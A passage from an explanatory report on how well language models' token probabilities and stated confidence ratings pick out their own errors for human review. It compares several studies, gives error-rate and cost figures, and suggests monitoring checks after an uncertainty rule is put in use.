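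Hu calls the 94% "stated confidence", but it must come from the token probabilities, because the 1-to-10 ratings had an average ECE of only 0.11, which rules out a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities for every model, but worse at ranking errors.

The third column below gives the error rate among the remaining texts after a user reviews the half with the least confident token probabilities. The last two columns give the average error rate among accepted texts as a user accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. If confidence were unrelated to errors, all the figures in a row would be about the same.

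| Model | Error rate, all texts | After reviewing the least confident half | Average, token probabilities | Average, stated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 8.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 24.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 30.0% | 32.9% |

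Reviewing the less confident half of a model's answers would find 84% of the errors for Qwen2.5-32B but only 62% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 50% for a random half. The stated ratings were nearly as good as the token probabilities for Qwen2.5-7B and almost useless for OLMo-2-7B. These are small models by current standards, so the figures may not apply to newer models.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) used only stated confidence to choose which tweets about earthquakes, floods and other disasters to check. Four models decided whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid, or which of five kinds of information it contained. A second prompt then asked for the probability that the category was correct. The 20% of tweets with the lowest probabilities went to a simulated reviewer who was always right.

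This gave higher accuracy than reviewing a random 20% in 58 of the 64 combinations of model and disaster, and lower accuracy in one. The published accuracies imply that the reviews found roughly 54% of GPT-4o's errors, 46% of GPT-4o-mini's, about a third of Mistral 7B's and 29% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Random reviews would find 20%. Removing all the errors required checking nearly every tweet.

Dela Cruz and colleagues looked at some of the tweets that models selected for review and found that many fitted more than one category because they contained several kinds of information. This suggests that models can flag such items, although models in the bioassay study did not. It also casts doubt on the assumption of a perfect reviewer, because a person may not choose the gold label either.

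The researchers also tried a faster method, in which they gave the model a list of classified tweets and asked it to pick the ones most likely to be wrong. Llama took about 3 seconds for 100 tweets, compared with 18 seconds using separate prompts. But models often returned the wrong number of tweets or altered their identifiers, and their choices changed when the researchers shuffled the list. Asking a model to mark the most uncertain tenth of a batch HIGH could cause the same problems.

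*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model trained to predict when a language model's content moderation decisions were wrong. The predictor used the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. The researchers estimated that a review cost 64% as much as a missed error, based on reviewers' pay and the expected loss of customers. At that ratio, a review saves money only if an item has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, so reviewing even the HIGH items in the invented set would not save money.

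The published savings are too large because the cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, the published cost fell from $127 without reviews to $38 with them. The published figures imply that the predictor sent 148 items to review and caught about 95 of the 135 errors. The reviews cost about $89 and the missed errors about $38, for a total of about $127, so the reviews only broke even.

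The predictor was still far more efficient than using the gap between the two most likely answers, which needed 331 reviews to catch about 103 errors. Leaving stated confidence out of the predictor raised the published cost by roughly 5% to 15%, which suggests stated confidence added some information, but Bachar and colleagues did not test it on its own.

Their distinction between two kinds of inconclusive answer could also help users of uncertainty labels. They recommend sending an item to a senior reviewer when the evidence is inconclusive, and revising the policy when it is unclear. A HIGH label alone does not show which case applies, so a prompt could also ask for a short reason.

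### Checks after the rule is in use

If reviewers see only HIGH and MEDIUM items, they miss all the errors at LOW, which make up two thirds of the total in the invented set. If the error rate at LOW doubled from 5% to 10%, missed errors would double too, but the reviewed items might look the same as before. Some LOW items therefore always need a human check, even if the errors corrected would not by themselves justify the work.

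A random sample of 200 LOW items a month would usually be enough to detect such a change. At an error rate of 5%, the sample would contain 10 errors on average. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more errors would do so in about 4% of months if the rate stayed at 5%, and in about 86% of months if it rose to 10%. Detecting smaller changes would require larger samples or several months of results.

After a change of prompt, the labels need a full new check, not just the monthly sample. When Hu reworded the moderation instructions without changing their meaning, Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark fell from 97% to 49%. In a task about moral judgments, swapping the letters of the two options reduced the share of immoral actions that OLMo-2-7B missed from 80% to 2%, but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%.

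If only the mix of categories has changed, the user can get a provisional estimate by applying each category's old error rates to the new counts. This assumes that the model handles each category as well as before, which only new human labels can confirm.
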